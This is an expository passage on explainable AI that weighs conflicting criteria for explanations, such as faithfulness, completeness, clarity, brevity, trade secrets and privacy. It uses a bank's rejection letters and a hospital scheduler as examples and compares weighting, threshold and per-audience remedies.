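Accuracy and brevity are the usual example of criteria that can conflict. Phillips and colleagues discuss an official alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so it would score badly for accuracy on some measures, but people who have to reach a shelter need something they can read in a second. More detail might still help those who have learned to ignore such alerts after several false alarms.

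Part of this conflict comes from different definitions of fidelity. According to *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), leaving out steps or minor factors makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true of the system. By that definition, the tornado alert is fully faithful but incomplete. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats completeness as part of fidelity, so any short answer loses some fidelity. A contract that requires "high fidelity" should therefore specify which meaning it uses. Separating completeness from fidelity seems better, because a user can ask for a missing detail but has no reason to ask about a false one.

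Accuracy and ease of understanding still conflict when the true reason is hard to put simply. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) holds that explanations need only be sufficiently accurate and truthful, and that giving up some accuracy may be worthwhile if it helps the user understand. This is harmless when a robot reports "below freezing" instead of −0.4 degrees, but riskier when a network has combined forty features of a photograph and the explanation mentions only the one that people find easiest to picture. The paper also requires an explanation to satisfy the user's desire to know, but the empty explanations in Eiband's diet app came close to doing that without giving any information.

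In Nauta's list, consistency can conflict with correctness, though both are in the column on truth. For methods that observe only a model's inputs and outputs, consistency means that two models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanation. But a single explanation can't correctly describe both the calculator that adds and the one that looks the answer up, even though their outputs are the same. Coherence can also conflict with correctness, as it did for the farmer who was more willing to believe in jagged leaves than in jagged shadows.

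The conflict between completeness and trade secrets grows with the number of explanations. Phillips and colleagues point out that one explanation may reveal little, while many together could expose how a system works. Suppose the bank tells rejected applicants only which rule they broke, and a competitor wants to know its limit on repayments as a share of income. The competitor submits an invented application at 50 per cent. If the bank rejects it for that reason, the next is at 25 per cent, and if the bank accepts that, the next is at 37.5. Each attempt halves the range, so seven are enough to find the limit to within one percentage point (100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8). If the bank's rejection letters also state how low the share needed to be, one rejection is enough. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its decisions. Language models can now answer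 repeated follow-up questions, so a competitor would have little trouble collecting many explanations.

Explaining a decision to one person can also harm another. Suppose the hospital's scheduler refused Howard a day shift because Zelda had a medical appointment. The full reason would help Howard see that the program had treated him fairly, but it would reveal something private about Zelda. Privacy is also a concern when a system tailors its explanations. Leue's R9 calls for a model of the user, so the system has to collect information about the people it tailors explanations to, which not everyone will want.

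### Thresholds, weights and separate versions

The simplest way to settle such conflicts is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose the bank's staff score two letters to Maria out of ten on each criterion.

| | Faithful | Clear | Short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A: "The repayments are too high for your income." | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Letter B: both grounds, and what would have to change | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7.0 |

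With equal weights, letter A, which hides the real reason, scores higher. Doubling the weight on faithfulness reverses the order, to 6.0 for A and 7.75 for B, but the bank chooses the weights and could equally double the one for brevity. An average also hides what went wrong, while separate figures would show it. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) rejects any single measure because there are many types of explanation. It recommends something like a food nutrition label, listing an explanation's intended purpose and separate figures for its interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness and faithfulness. An auditor could then see the 2, though Maria might not know how to interpret it.

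A minimum threshold prevents clarity and brevity from making up for a false reason. If the bank requires at least 8 for faithfulness, letter A is rejected, however well it reads. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* takes roughly this view. It keeps fidelity fixed and allows less simplification as the stakes rise, and it has domain experts and the organisation that uses the system decide which factors an explanation must always mention. *Unifying VXAI* also makes fidelity the foundation of evaluation and treats efficiency as a bonus. The Court's judgment similarly requires an explanation to be both true to the procedure and intelligible, so a perfectly true formula still fails because it is not intelligible.

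Thresholds have two weaknesses. They are only as good as the measurements behind them, and nobody can yet measure the faithfulness of a neural network's explanation as reliably as its length. They can also rule out every explanation, if none is both faithful and understandable. In that case the organisation should admit that it can't explain the decision, and for a decision like Maria's it should consider a simpler model.

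When criteria conflict, weights and thresholds determine which one prevails, but giving each audience its own explanation can remove the conflict. Maria gets both grounds in plain language, and the bank's auditor gets the log, with the limits and the order of the tests. The Court applied the same idea to trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal one must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that national law can't decide the matter in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally excluding access where it would endanger a trade secret. The scheduler could handle Howard's question the same way, by telling him that another nurse had a stronger claim to the shift and letting a manager check the details.

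Writing separate explanations for each audience costs more, and audiences are less distinct than the plan assumes. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which Hoffman and others found that people take on the viewpoints of different roles at different times. Once Maria decides to appeal, she becomes something like an investigator, and the short letter is no longer enough. Separate versions also make it easier to tell each audience what it wants to hear. Moore and Paris required that all the explanations in one conversation form a coherent set, and the same rule would help here. If the bank generates Maria's letter and the auditor's report from one log, the two can differ in detail but still give the same reasons, and an auditor who reads both can check that they do.
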